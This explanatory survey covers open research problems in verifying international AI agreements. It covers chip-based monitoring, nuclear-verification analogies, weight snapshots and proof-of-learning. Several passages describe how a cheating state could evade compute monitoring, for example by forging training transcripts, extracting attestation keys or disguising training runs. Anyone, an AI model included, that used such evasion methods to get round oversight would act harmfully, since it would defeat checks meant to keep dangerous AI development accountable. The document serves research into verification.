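# Open-Problem Lists for Verifying International AI Agreements

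## What verifying an AI agreement involves, and who has listed the missing tools

Verifying an international AI agreement means that states check whether the other parties are following the rules they accepted about developing or using AI. A treaty might cap the computation that goes into a single model, require safety tests before a model reaches millions of users, limit the size of data centres, or stop the development of more capable systems for some years. Checking any of these rules requires finding out how a rival state has used its computers, which the rival will have military and commercial reasons to keep private. Since 2023, several research groups have listed the tools that verification would need and which of them do not exist yet.

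Verification ends with a finding, and what a state does about a bad one (sanctions, export controls, leaving the agreement or, in the extreme, an attack) is enforcement, which most of this literature sets aside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes this division from nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Some hardware combines verification and enforcement. A chip that blocks forbidden jobs both proves and compels compliance, and it gives whoever controls the lock a way to disable a rival's computers.

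### Why states want to check first

When an interviewer asked US Vice President Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know whether the United States should, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes the exchange. His worry is reasonable. If a badly secured AI system would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, a state that secures only its own systems slows its own industry for little gain, because it still faces the danger from everyone else's.

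Game theorists model this as a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by cheating while the other complies, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Repetition can make restraint stable, since cheating today costs the cheater the other side's restraint tomorrow, but only if the other side notices. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that fast detection does some of the work of patience. A little algebra shows how much. Let a state earn R per round when both comply, T when it cheats undetected, and P once the agreement has collapsed, with T > R > P. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next round relative to this one. If the other side needs n rounds to notice, cheating pays T for n rounds and P ever after, so complying is at least as good when

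δⁿ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and δ = 0.9, the agreement survives a detection delay of six rounds and fails at seven.

The model may overstate how effective verification is, because it assumes that the collapse of the agreement still hurts the cheater. That may be false if a secret project yields a lasting military lead. This is why Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for reliable warning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

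Arms control history mostly supports the view that states' willingness to sign an agreement depends on whether they can verify it. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verifying it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that covert violations would seriously threaten them. AI looks much closer to the chemical case, or worse. Harack and colleagues also set out a bleaker reading of the record, that no agreement has ever significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. If that reading is right, better verification tools will not be enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) avoid this difficulty by assuming worldwide political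 will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and ask what tools verification would then need.

### Prover, Verifier and the basic vocabulary

The literature borrows two terms from computer security. The Prover is the state or company whose compliance is in question, and the Verifier is the state or international body that checks it. In a treaty between two powers, each is both Prover and Verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats the Prover as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party lets inspectors in and gives them plausible records.

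Verification usually starts with a declaration, in which the Prover reports its chips, its data centres and the jobs they ran. The Verifier must establish that the declaration is correct and complete. Completeness is harder to establish, because a state can show an inspector a data centre but has no comparable way to show that it has no undeclared ones.

The declared jobs involve AI models. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, a long computation that adjusts them step by step using large amounts of data. They then shape the model's behaviour with a shorter round of training called fine-tuning. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs.

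Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used as the unit of computing capacity, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that peak, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 3,200 H100s for three months. Baker and colleagues' threshold for "large-scale" activity is similar, at thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

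Weights are also what a Prover most wants to protect, because anyone who copies them has the model. The resulting conflict, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, predates AI. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected his regime.

Two pieces of cryptography ease the conflict and recur in nearly every proposal. The first is the hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that reveals nothing useful about the contents, and any change to the file produces a different string. A Prover can therefore hand over hashes of its records without giving away secrets, and cannot substitute altered records later. The Verifier then picks some hashes at random and demands the matching files, to check in a secure facility. If a fraction p of the records is false,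 k random checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing misreporting when one record in a thousand is false, however many records there are. A hash cannot show that a record was true in the first place, so much of the research concerns devices that would compute the hashes from the real data as it moves through a data centre.

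The other is attestation, in which a device uses a secret key stored in its hardware to sign a statement about itself, such as which software it is running or where it is. The statement can be trusted only if the key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that if a state extracts the key from one of its own chips, other chips can pose as that one, so its reported location is no longer evidence of where it is.

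### Why chips are the handle

Most of the lists build on AI chips, the processors specialised for training and running models. Baker and colleagues compare the inputs to AI by how specialised each one is and how much physical space it takes up. Chips are specialised and have a large physical footprint. Electricity also has a large footprint, but the rest of the economy uses it too, so accounting for it would intrude on much activity unrelated to AI. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space. Harack and colleagues add that it would be extremely difficult for a Prover to show credibly that nobody had copied a dataset, and that monitoring all the relevant people is probably infeasible.

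Chip production is also concentrated, with a handful of companies designing and fabricating the hardware for frontier AI and fewer than 20 facilities making the cutting-edge chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors can start counting chips at those facilities. A count makes it easier to show that a state has no forbidden project. If the state owns a known number of chips and can account for nearly all of their working hours, it has little capacity left for one. This argument fails if the state has a secret factory, though money and engineers that go into known production are not available for a hidden one.

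Counting chips is not enough, because the same hardware can serve different purposes. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same machines as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Nuclear verification has the same problem with centrifuges, which produce reactor fuel or, if run longer and in another configuration, bomb material. A Verifier therefore needs to know three things, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists in its *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work for the institute: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AIs can do.

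Chip-based verification also can't work below a certain scale. Baker and colleagues estimate that a hundred high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s, so a treaty that tried to police tens of AI chips would have to police consumer electronics. Stolen or copied weights can also run on consumer hardware. And as algorithms improve, the same amount of computation yields more capability each year. Baker and colleagues accept that no treaty could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest capabilities while defences catch up. The approach therefore depends on the most dangerous systems continuing to need a lot of specialised hardware. Shavit states this assumption openly and says people still disagree about it.

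### The main lists

Five documents supply most of the agenda.

| Date | List | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Shavit (Harvard) | One monitoring design for large training runs, broken into narrow technical problems |
| August 2024 | Wasil and colleagues | Ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres, from satellites to chips that report on their own use |
| November 2024 | Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) | Mechanisms for three sample policy goals, with rough estimates of feasibility and development time |
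| July 2025 | Harack and colleagues (Oxford) | Five families of agreement, a judgement of how verifiable each is, and seven research directions |
| July 2025 | Baker and colleagues (led from RAND, a US research organisation) | Four subgoals, six layers of verification, and a table of open research problems |

The lists cover different kinds of things. Shavit tried to list problems whose solution would be enough for a working system, and acknowledged that if some proved unsolvable, the design would have to change or offer weaker guarantees. Wasil and colleagues listed verification methods. States could use half of these (satellite imagery, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence) without the suspect's consent, and already use them for other purposes. Wasil and colleagues describe their selection as unsystematic.

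Harack and colleagues start from the agreements instead, and make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many sites at little cost, that algorithms improve fast, that armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and that treaties will cover even those uses. On these assumptions, they judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources toward a shared goal. They think states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect states to have only a limited ability to verify agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

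Their research directions follow from the middle case. They want work on how well confidential computing (chip features that run code in an area even the machine's owner can't access) withstands extremely sophisticated attacks, on hardware that commits to network traffic, and on ways to inspect and monitor data-centre equipment. They also want a roadmap to a neutral data centre that both sides trust with secrets, containerised data centres that a military could move to undisclosed places, methods for verifying finished chips or manufacturing them jointly, and tests of whether training data, code and inference records comply with a rule.

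Agreement among these lists counts for less than agreement among five separate opinions would, because the field is small and the same people worked on several of them. Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, Miles Brundage is an author of both reports of July 2025, and Baker and colleagues thank Harack, Scher and Shavit for comments. Researchers are still producing lists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy that covers enforcement as well as verification, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the nuclear agency's methods one at a time.

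### What makes a problem "open"

Baker and colleagues selected open problems that were fairly hard, neglected relative to their difficulty, potentially important to verification, and unlikely to produce a technology that governments would abuse. The last criterion ruled out better lie detectors. They found that, as of early 2025, most of the remaining problems were receiving little or no work.

The missing tools have been neglected because ordinary computer security nearly always relies on a trusted party. A company that rents computers in the cloud may distrust the cloud operator, but it trusts the chip's designer, and the chip's security features then protect it from the operator. Under a treaty, the designer, the factory, the cloud operator and the user may all take orders from one government and collude against the Verifier. The Verifier therefore needs tools that are unnecessary when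 the designer and the chip can be trusted, such as a method for comparing a finished chip with its published design, and external sensors that estimate a chip's workload without relying on its own counters. Several of the security experts whom Baker's team interviewed remarked on how far this situation was from the threats they usually consider.

Existing products reflect the usual assumptions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing good enough for commercial models today, but notes that its makers did not design it to withstand a great power and that it might be foolhardy to bet on it against the United States or China. Scher and Thiergart picture a violator willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion alone. (How strong an attacker each mechanism can withstand is a question for the later discussion of tamper resistance.)

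States also have options that a cloud customer lacks. They can send inspectors, install cameras, or build equipment together, and Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Some problems therefore remain open only as long as governments refuse each other this access. A list of open problems cannot show how long that will be, but it can show which problems its authors judged hardest. Researchers have since begun to design and test some of the missing tools, which raises the question of which of those problems have seen progress.

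## Nuclear disarmament verification research as a model

For about thirty years, nuclear disarmament researchers have studied how an inspector could confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning the warhead's design. The Verifier of an AI treaty would face the same difficulty, except that the secrets would be model weights and training methods. The nuclear researchers have had government laboratories, real plutonium and cooperative hosts, so their progress gives some idea of how far research alone can go toward solving such a problem.

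### Safeguards and arms control

Nuclear verification takes two main forms. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from the nuclear weapons field, complain that people writing about AI often conflate the two.

IAEA safeguards check civilian material inside a state. Governments without nuclear weapons report what nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors try to detect any diversion before the material could be made into a bomb. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND list, writes that inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. They take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect a large theft from a few of them, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims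 for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection. Its safeguards budget in 2022 was about $150 million.

States verify each other's compliance with arms-control agreements, and their methods depend on what they agreed. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the later START treaties on long-range ones, Washington and Moscow exchanged lists of their missiles and bases. They checked these lists, mostly by counting items and measuring their length, using satellites and 10 to 28 on-site inspections a year. Test bans rely on distant sensors instead.

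Writers on AI usually take nuclear safeguards as their model for monitoring what a country's companies do with their chips. But most states that accept safeguards have already given up nuclear weapons. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would open their most valued strategic programmes to each other, as in arms control. Such a treaty would probably need both safeguards-style accounting of chips and arms-control-style reciprocity.

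### Attribute tests and the information barrier

Past treaties mostly avoided inspecting warheads directly. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that deployed weapons sit in silos or on submarines and bombers, which are easy to count. A warhead in storage has no such platform, so an inspector has to measure its radiation, and a good enough measurement reveals the warhead's design.

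From 1996 to 2002 Russia, the United States and the IAEA tried to solve this for plutonium from weapons programmes, in what they called the Trilateral Initiative. Thomas Shea headed the agency's office for it. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, reports that the partners first looked for an instrument that could measure freely and still be unable to extract a secret. They found none, and settled on an attribute test behind an information barrier, which works as follows:

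1. The two sides agree on unclassified properties, or attributes, that the object must have. The Initiative chose three: the object contains plutonium, it holds at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as Russian and American weapons do), and its mass exceeds an agreed minimum.
2. Detectors measure the sealed container. A gamma-ray spectrometer identifies the isotopes, and a neutron counter helps to establish the mass.
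3. A computer compares the readings with the agreed thresholds. The readings are secret, and the inspector never sees them.
4. The device displays "pass" or "fail".

The partners deliberately set a modest goal here. They considered verifying that each object was a warhead, or tracking warheads from the moment they came off a missile, but decided only to accept plutonium in secret shapes without checking whether it had come from weapons. Even so, they judged that the plants converting the plutonium to fuel would need building plans that both sides had approved. The same idea appears in AI proposals for jointly trusted data centres.

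By November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to a model agreement, and in 2002 the working group reported that it had found no technical obstacle. The Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in the project than their predecessors, and the parties ended it. Scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, although there was no agreement under which to use it.

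A barrier also has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. The host must be sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that its result is genuine, even though the host probably holds the device most of the time. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a joint design meant to meet both needs, of which each country built one copy. A radiation detector sent data to a battery-powered unit made from ordinary commercial parts, which lit a green or red lamp and then erased the data. Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and could then examine the one removed.

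The two countries tested the devices in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear state dismantling an "Odin" bomb, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium, and British staff played the inspectors. The inspectors marked their seals with glitter scattered randomly in glue, and compared photographs to see whether anyone had replaced a seal. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could take measurements unsupervised. But the barrier confirmed the declared material all four times it was used. At the end, the inspectors were highly confident that the object they had first seen was the one that reached the store.

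The inspectors couldn't show that the object had been an Odin bomb in the first place. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem", and they had no solution to it.

A later exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went worse. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the host team had instructions to put security first. The inspectors received no building plans and no information about how the container was made, so they couldn't judge whether their seals or detector would work on it, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. The barrier improved, and by 2012 it was measuring isotope ratios in real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, although the two governments still described it as a research tool in 2015.

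The closest AI counterpart to an attribute test is trying to tell training from other work by external signs, such as power draw or traffic between chips. Glaser and colleagues point out that once the parties have set the thresholds for an attribute test, a host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass. Likewise, a Prover who knows what training is supposed to look like from outside can disguise it.

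The information barrier resembles a device that would read a data centre's secret data and release only a verdict or a hash. The British and Norwegian engineers tried to make theirs trustworthy by keeping it simple enough to take apart and examine. They wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, to see which version would be easier to check. Nobody can examine an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors in this way, which is a reason to prefer small, separate monitoring devices to security features inside the chip.

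### Templates and zero-knowledge tests

The alternative to checking attributes is to use a template. Inspectors record a detailed radiation fingerprint of one warhead they accept as genuine and compare every later warhead with it. This method is harder to fool because it can distinguish types of warhead and reveal missing material, but the fingerprint is itself secret.

Glaser and colleagues addressed this problem with an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their illustration, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to show Bob that they hold equal numbers without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one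 bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts both buckets. If the totals are equal, so are the bags, but because Bob doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets, he learns almost nothing about how many were in the bags. If the bags differ, Alice can hide the difference only by making the buckets in one pair unequal to compensate, and Bob has a one in ten chance of leaving that pair unchecked. Over r repetitions, she escapes detection with probability 1/10ʳ.

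The warhead version, which Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) published as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, replaces the buckets with detectors and the marbles with neutrons. In the procedure Glaser (2015) describes, the host secretly loads two detector arrays with the negative of the reference warhead's neutron image. The inspector randomly picks which array goes behind the reference and which goes behind the warhead under test. A neutron beam then adds the positive image to each. If the objects match, the positive and negative images cancel out into a uniform grey, which the inspector can study freely because it contains no design information. To pass off a fake, the host must load one array with the fake's negative, but the inspector will put that array behind the wrong object half the time, so the host has a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five rounds undetected.

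Nobody records the secret image, so the inspector does not have to trust a computer to conceal it. Glaser and colleagues simulated the test on a simplified warhead, and it detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead. The US government then committed $3.5 million over five years to develop the idea. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed another method, which uses a physical counterpart of a hash that needs no electronics or software.

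These methods still depend on a genuine reference warhead, so the initialization problem remains. Delegates at a 2011 workshop held by Britain and Norway thought building confidence would be easier if inspectors could follow a weapon through more of its life.

The AI counterpart of template matching is for the Prover to commit to a record of a training run and for the Verifier to repeat parts of the run and compare the results. This looks easier than the warhead problem because a Verifier with the code, data and checkpoints can recompute a training step and check whether it produces the declared weights, whereas an inspector can't rebuild a warhead from its paperwork. Recomputation shows that the record is consistent, but not that the chips did nothing else. To establish that, the Verifier would need an account of the chips' working time.

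More countries have since joined the warhead work through the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). It held five exercises and technology demonstrations between March 2018 and December 2019, including one co-hosted by France and Germany, according to the *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Participants in an earlier paper exercise concluded that "tough challenges remain" but that international monitoring of warhead dismantlement should be possible, according to IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*. Governments have not yet written any of these instruments into a treaty. The work continues, and UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) announces six policy memos from a UN expert panel for 10 December 2026.

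### The lessons Baker drew

Baker found the record of the treaties that were put into practice encouraging. The strongest widely used verification system for each purpose (safeguards, arms limits and test bans) has had no known major failure. The global network of sensors for nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's tests.

This record includes few real attempts to cheat. The strongest safeguards, those under the Additional Protocol, have been tested against one known weapons programme, Iran's. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states covered by the protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Neither Washington nor Moscow seems to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed.

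The older safeguards failed repeatedly because they covered only the facilities that states declared, and Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Part of Iraq's programme ran in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and outsiders learned how advanced it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The negotiators had reportedly assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report hidden plants, and that few states could build a complete nuclear fuel industry alone. AI verification researchers could make a similar mistake if they perfect the monitoring of declared data centres and leave undeclared ones to someone else.

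Baker's own conclusion is qualified optimism about rules on training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. He expected three main sources of resistance and looked for a nuclear precedent for each:

- **Secrecy.** States have disclosed the locations of their missile bases and let inspectors stand close to secret centrifuges, missiles and warheads. AI developers might accept as much if the inspection method protected their data.
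- **Cost.** Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centres below or near that of nuclear safeguards. Changes to chip design and lost computing time would come on top.
- **Lack of precedent.** Every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. Safeguards began with research reactors, and inspectors saw intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

He therefore recommended developing private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware, and setting up a limited inspection system early, with powers that states could extend later. The second recommendation is easy to overlook among the lists of technical problems. After Iraq, the IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, but each state had to ratify wider access for inspectors, and ratification has taken years longer and remains incomplete.

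### Where chips differ from plutonium

Baker notes that chips and uranium are both dual-use, but their misuse leaves different evidence. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect, as they did at three undeclared sites in Iran. A chip used for a month to train a forbidden model looks the same afterward. Baker acknowledges that AI has no obvious equivalent of this sampling, and that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify a violation from software or computer hardware.

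The number of chips is also a problem, and random sampling only partly solves it. The Trilateral Initiative planned its samples around a violation involving 1 per cent of the stock. About 230 random checks would find at least one affected item with 90 per cent probability, however large the stock. But 1 per cent of ten million chips is 100,000 chips, enough for a very large training run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy only about 3,200 chips for three months. To find at least one of those chips among the ten million with the same probability, the Verifier would need about 7,200 checks, each of which must establish what the chip has been doing. That looks feasible if the chips keep reliable logs, but not if an engineer has to examine each one by hand.

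The more serious difference is that model weights can be copied. Accounting for plutonium works because a kilogram in a monitored store can't also be in a bomb. But a state could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive, so verified dismantlement has no real equivalent for a finished model. The Verifier has to detect the training while it is happening, which makes a test ban a closer precedent than a warhead count.

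AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA still uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount needed for one weapon, though critics have long called its estimates too high. An AI threshold could become outdated within a year or two. This faster pace strengthens Baker's case for flexible powers. It also weakens his case for gradual growth, because six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the model text of the Additional Protocol.

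*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also objects that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. This is a strong argument against treaties about what models will do, but a weaker one against limits on computing, since chips and electricity are physical and measurable. Baker also notes that chip factories are less scattered than uranium sources and nuclear facilities, which favours AI verification.

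### Politics and technical readiness

Panda and McKeon's main caution to AI researchers is that politics, domestic and international, has been the primary obstacle to strong nuclear verification. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, claims nearly the opposite: that non-proliferation happened largely because technology let rivals check each other's promises. The treaty record mostly supports Panda and McKeon. Under New START, the 2010 treaty, inspectors counted a missile's warheads by opening its front end and looking at the shapes under a soft cover, which took consent more than technology. The first arms limits, in 1972, relied on satellites because the Soviet Union feared spying and refused any inspections.

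Technical and political difficulty can also be hard to separate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. But each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept, rather than taking it from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

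The usual reply is that technical work should start early so that it is ready when politics changes. Panda and McKeon themselves recommend this, along with an exchange between nuclear and AI experts. Test-ban history supports them. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the force of underground explosions in two Joint Verification Experiments, one at each country's test site. Two years later, the two governments ratified treaties that limited such explosions and provided for on-site measurement. Similarly, the IAEA could act soon after the Iraqi discovery partly because it already had legal powers it had never used, such as the power to take environmental samples.

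The Trilateral Initiative had its methods ready, but political interest faded. Britain and Norway are allies with strong reasons to cooperate, yet they couldn't prove that an object presented as a nuclear weapon was one. Politics explains why several treaties stalled, but it doesn't explain that failure, so AI researchers have reason to doubt that goodwill will remove their hardest problems.

Daley doubts that better instruments will always make agreement easier, because improved analysis lets an inspector infer more from the same data, including things the host never agreed to reveal. A host who realises this will restrict access, and the remaining uncertainty gives the treaty's domestic opponents grounds to demand more access. Information barriers limit what the inspector can infer, but in the British exercise of 2010 strict secrecy left the inspectors unsure what they had seen. Daley also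 thinks AI offers a weaker basis for restraint than nuclear weapons did. Some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting parity, but a state that expects a lasting monopoly from winning an AI race has little reason to give its rival warning.

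## Shavit's 2023 design: weight snapshots and proofs of training

Shavit's monitoring design relies on a Verifier with the right files being able to repeat part of a training run, an advantage that warhead inspectors lack. It aims to give governments high confidence that nobody has used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. The rules could cover the run's total FLOP, its data, its settings (such as how much of it was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward), or the finished model's test scores.

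### The three parts

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights and give each chip a piece, called a shard, which changes at every training step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) takes weight snapshots. It interrupts the job at random moments, copies the shard to storage that the Prover keeps, and records a hash of it. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the Verifier trusts. The timing must be random because a Prover who knew when to expect a snapshot could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.

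The Verifier can learn nothing from a shard alone, since it is only a list of millions or billions of numbers. But the run's data, code and settings almost completely determine those numbers, so the Prover must keep a training transcript for every run: the data in the order used, the code and settings, and full copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints. For each snapshot, the Prover hands over hashes of the transcript that it claims produced the snapshot. The two sides then test whether the transcript does lead to the snapshot, using a cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. If it does, the Verifier knows what the chip was doing and can compare the transcript with the rules. Small runs need transcripts too, because the Verifier can't tell from a shard how large a run it came from.

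The supply chain comes last. The Verifier needs a directory of all AI chips and their owners, or the Prover could train on chips that no inspector will ever pick. (How to find such chips is a problem for a later section.)

Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location. They confirm each chip's serial number, read the logged hashes and look for tampering. Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited access to its own chips can defeat the firmware, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage.

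The narrower problems on Shavit's list are:

- writing firmware that logs snapshots and that the owner can't disable, fake or replace with an older version, even with the chipmaker's help
- finding which region of a chip's memory holds the weights, since programs arrange memory differently
- telling AI training apart from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling
- showing that a chip took part only in a small run, without a full transcript
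- testing transcripts in a way that is cheap to run and hard to fool
- maintaining trusted clusters that can run each type of chip's work
- keeping the directory of chips complete, and confirming that each chip's logging hardware is sound

Shavit accepts that some chips must stay outside the scheme until someone can reliably distinguish training from other work. Until then, the scheme's guarantee would cover only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor, which is a large concession in a treaty between rivals.

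### How many chips to inspect

When a fraction p of the records is false, k independent picks all land on true ones with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives the detection formula introduced earlier:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Solving for k gives the number of checks needed for a chosen P:

k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

For a 90 per cent chance and a small p, this comes to about 2.3/p.

For chips, p is the share of the Prover's chips that took part in the forbidden run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip logged a snapshot of it. In one of Shavit's examples, the Prover owns 100,000 H100s, and the threshold is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated compute needed to train a 280-billion-parameter model with DeepMind's Chinchilla recipe. Snapshots from before the run crosses the threshold don't prove a violation, because the Prover could have stopped there. Shavit therefore considers a run that reaches twice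 the threshold and counts only snapshots from the second half.

1. At its peak, an H100 performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The second half of the run takes about 115,000 chip-days.
2. Spread over a year, that work occupies 314 chips, or 0.314 per cent of the stock.
3. Each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that it logs at least one in a 30-day monitoring period is 1 − e⁻³, about 95 per cent.
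4. So p is about 0.00298, and a 90 per cent chance of detection takes 771 inspections a year, or roughly 63 a month.

If the Prover had ten million H100s, catching the same run would take about 77,000 inspections. Shavit also considers a later scenario with ten million chips, each three times as fast, which would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Small runs are much harder to find. To catch one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 24,000 chips a year.

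The Prover gains little by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each chip goes through more rounds of inspection, so even a run a hundred times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

This assumes that a sampled snapshot always exposes the run. If the Verifier's test of the transcript catches a lie only half the time, p halves and the number of inspections needed doubles. If the Prover can forge transcripts that always pass, no number of inspections will expose the run.

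### Proof-of-learning

Shavit's starting point for the transcript test was a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed partly for ownership disputes. A thief who copies a model gets the weights but not the history of their training, so the real owner can prove ownership by producing that history. The method works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records the settings, which data went into each step, and a hash of that data.
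2. The Verifier examines the starting weights. They must look like random draws from a declared distribution, or come with a proof of their own.
3. The Verifier measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and picks the largest moves, where a forger's shortcuts are easiest to detect.
4. For each pick, the Verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
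5. The segment passes if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a tolerance, δ.

The Verifier can't demand an exact match because chips add many numbers in parallel, the order can vary between runs, and each order rounds slightly differently. These differences carry into later steps. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, and replayed the entire training with the same starting weights and data order. The replayed model ended up about 96 per cent as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. When they replayed single steps, the error was about 0.1 per cent of that distance.

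Software that forces more repeatable arithmetic cut the whole-run error to 57 per cent, but it slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not help with a larger network, ResNet-50. Replaying short segments works better, because the Verifier can set δ above the noise of an honest segment but well below the distance between unrelated models. Saving a checkpoint once per pass through the data, as developers often do anyway, was frequent enough.

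Later researchers forged proofs that passed checks of this kind, which showed that a tolerance loose enough to accept genuine proofs despite ordinary hardware variation can also admit false ones.

A treaty verifier must also guard against a stronger forger than the one Jia and colleagues consider. Their forger wants to spend less than the original training cost. Shavit's Prover carried out the real training, knows the true transcript, and may be willing to pay double to hide it. Shavit named this harder requirement proof-of-training-transcript and left it unsolved. The Verifier has one advantage because the Prover must commit to a transcript before knowing how it will be tested. The Verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

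### What a model remembers

Replay is expensive, so a Verifier can afford it for only a few segments. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test cheap enough to apply to all of them. They found that just after a language model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than comparable text it has never seen, and that this advantage then fades. They measure it as

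M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on passage d),

where W is a checkpoint and loss is the model's prediction error. In an honest transcript, M for each block of data is highest at the checkpoint saved right after that block. If the Prover made the checkpoint up, the peak is missing. Testing 1 per cent of the data in each segment costs about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in training.

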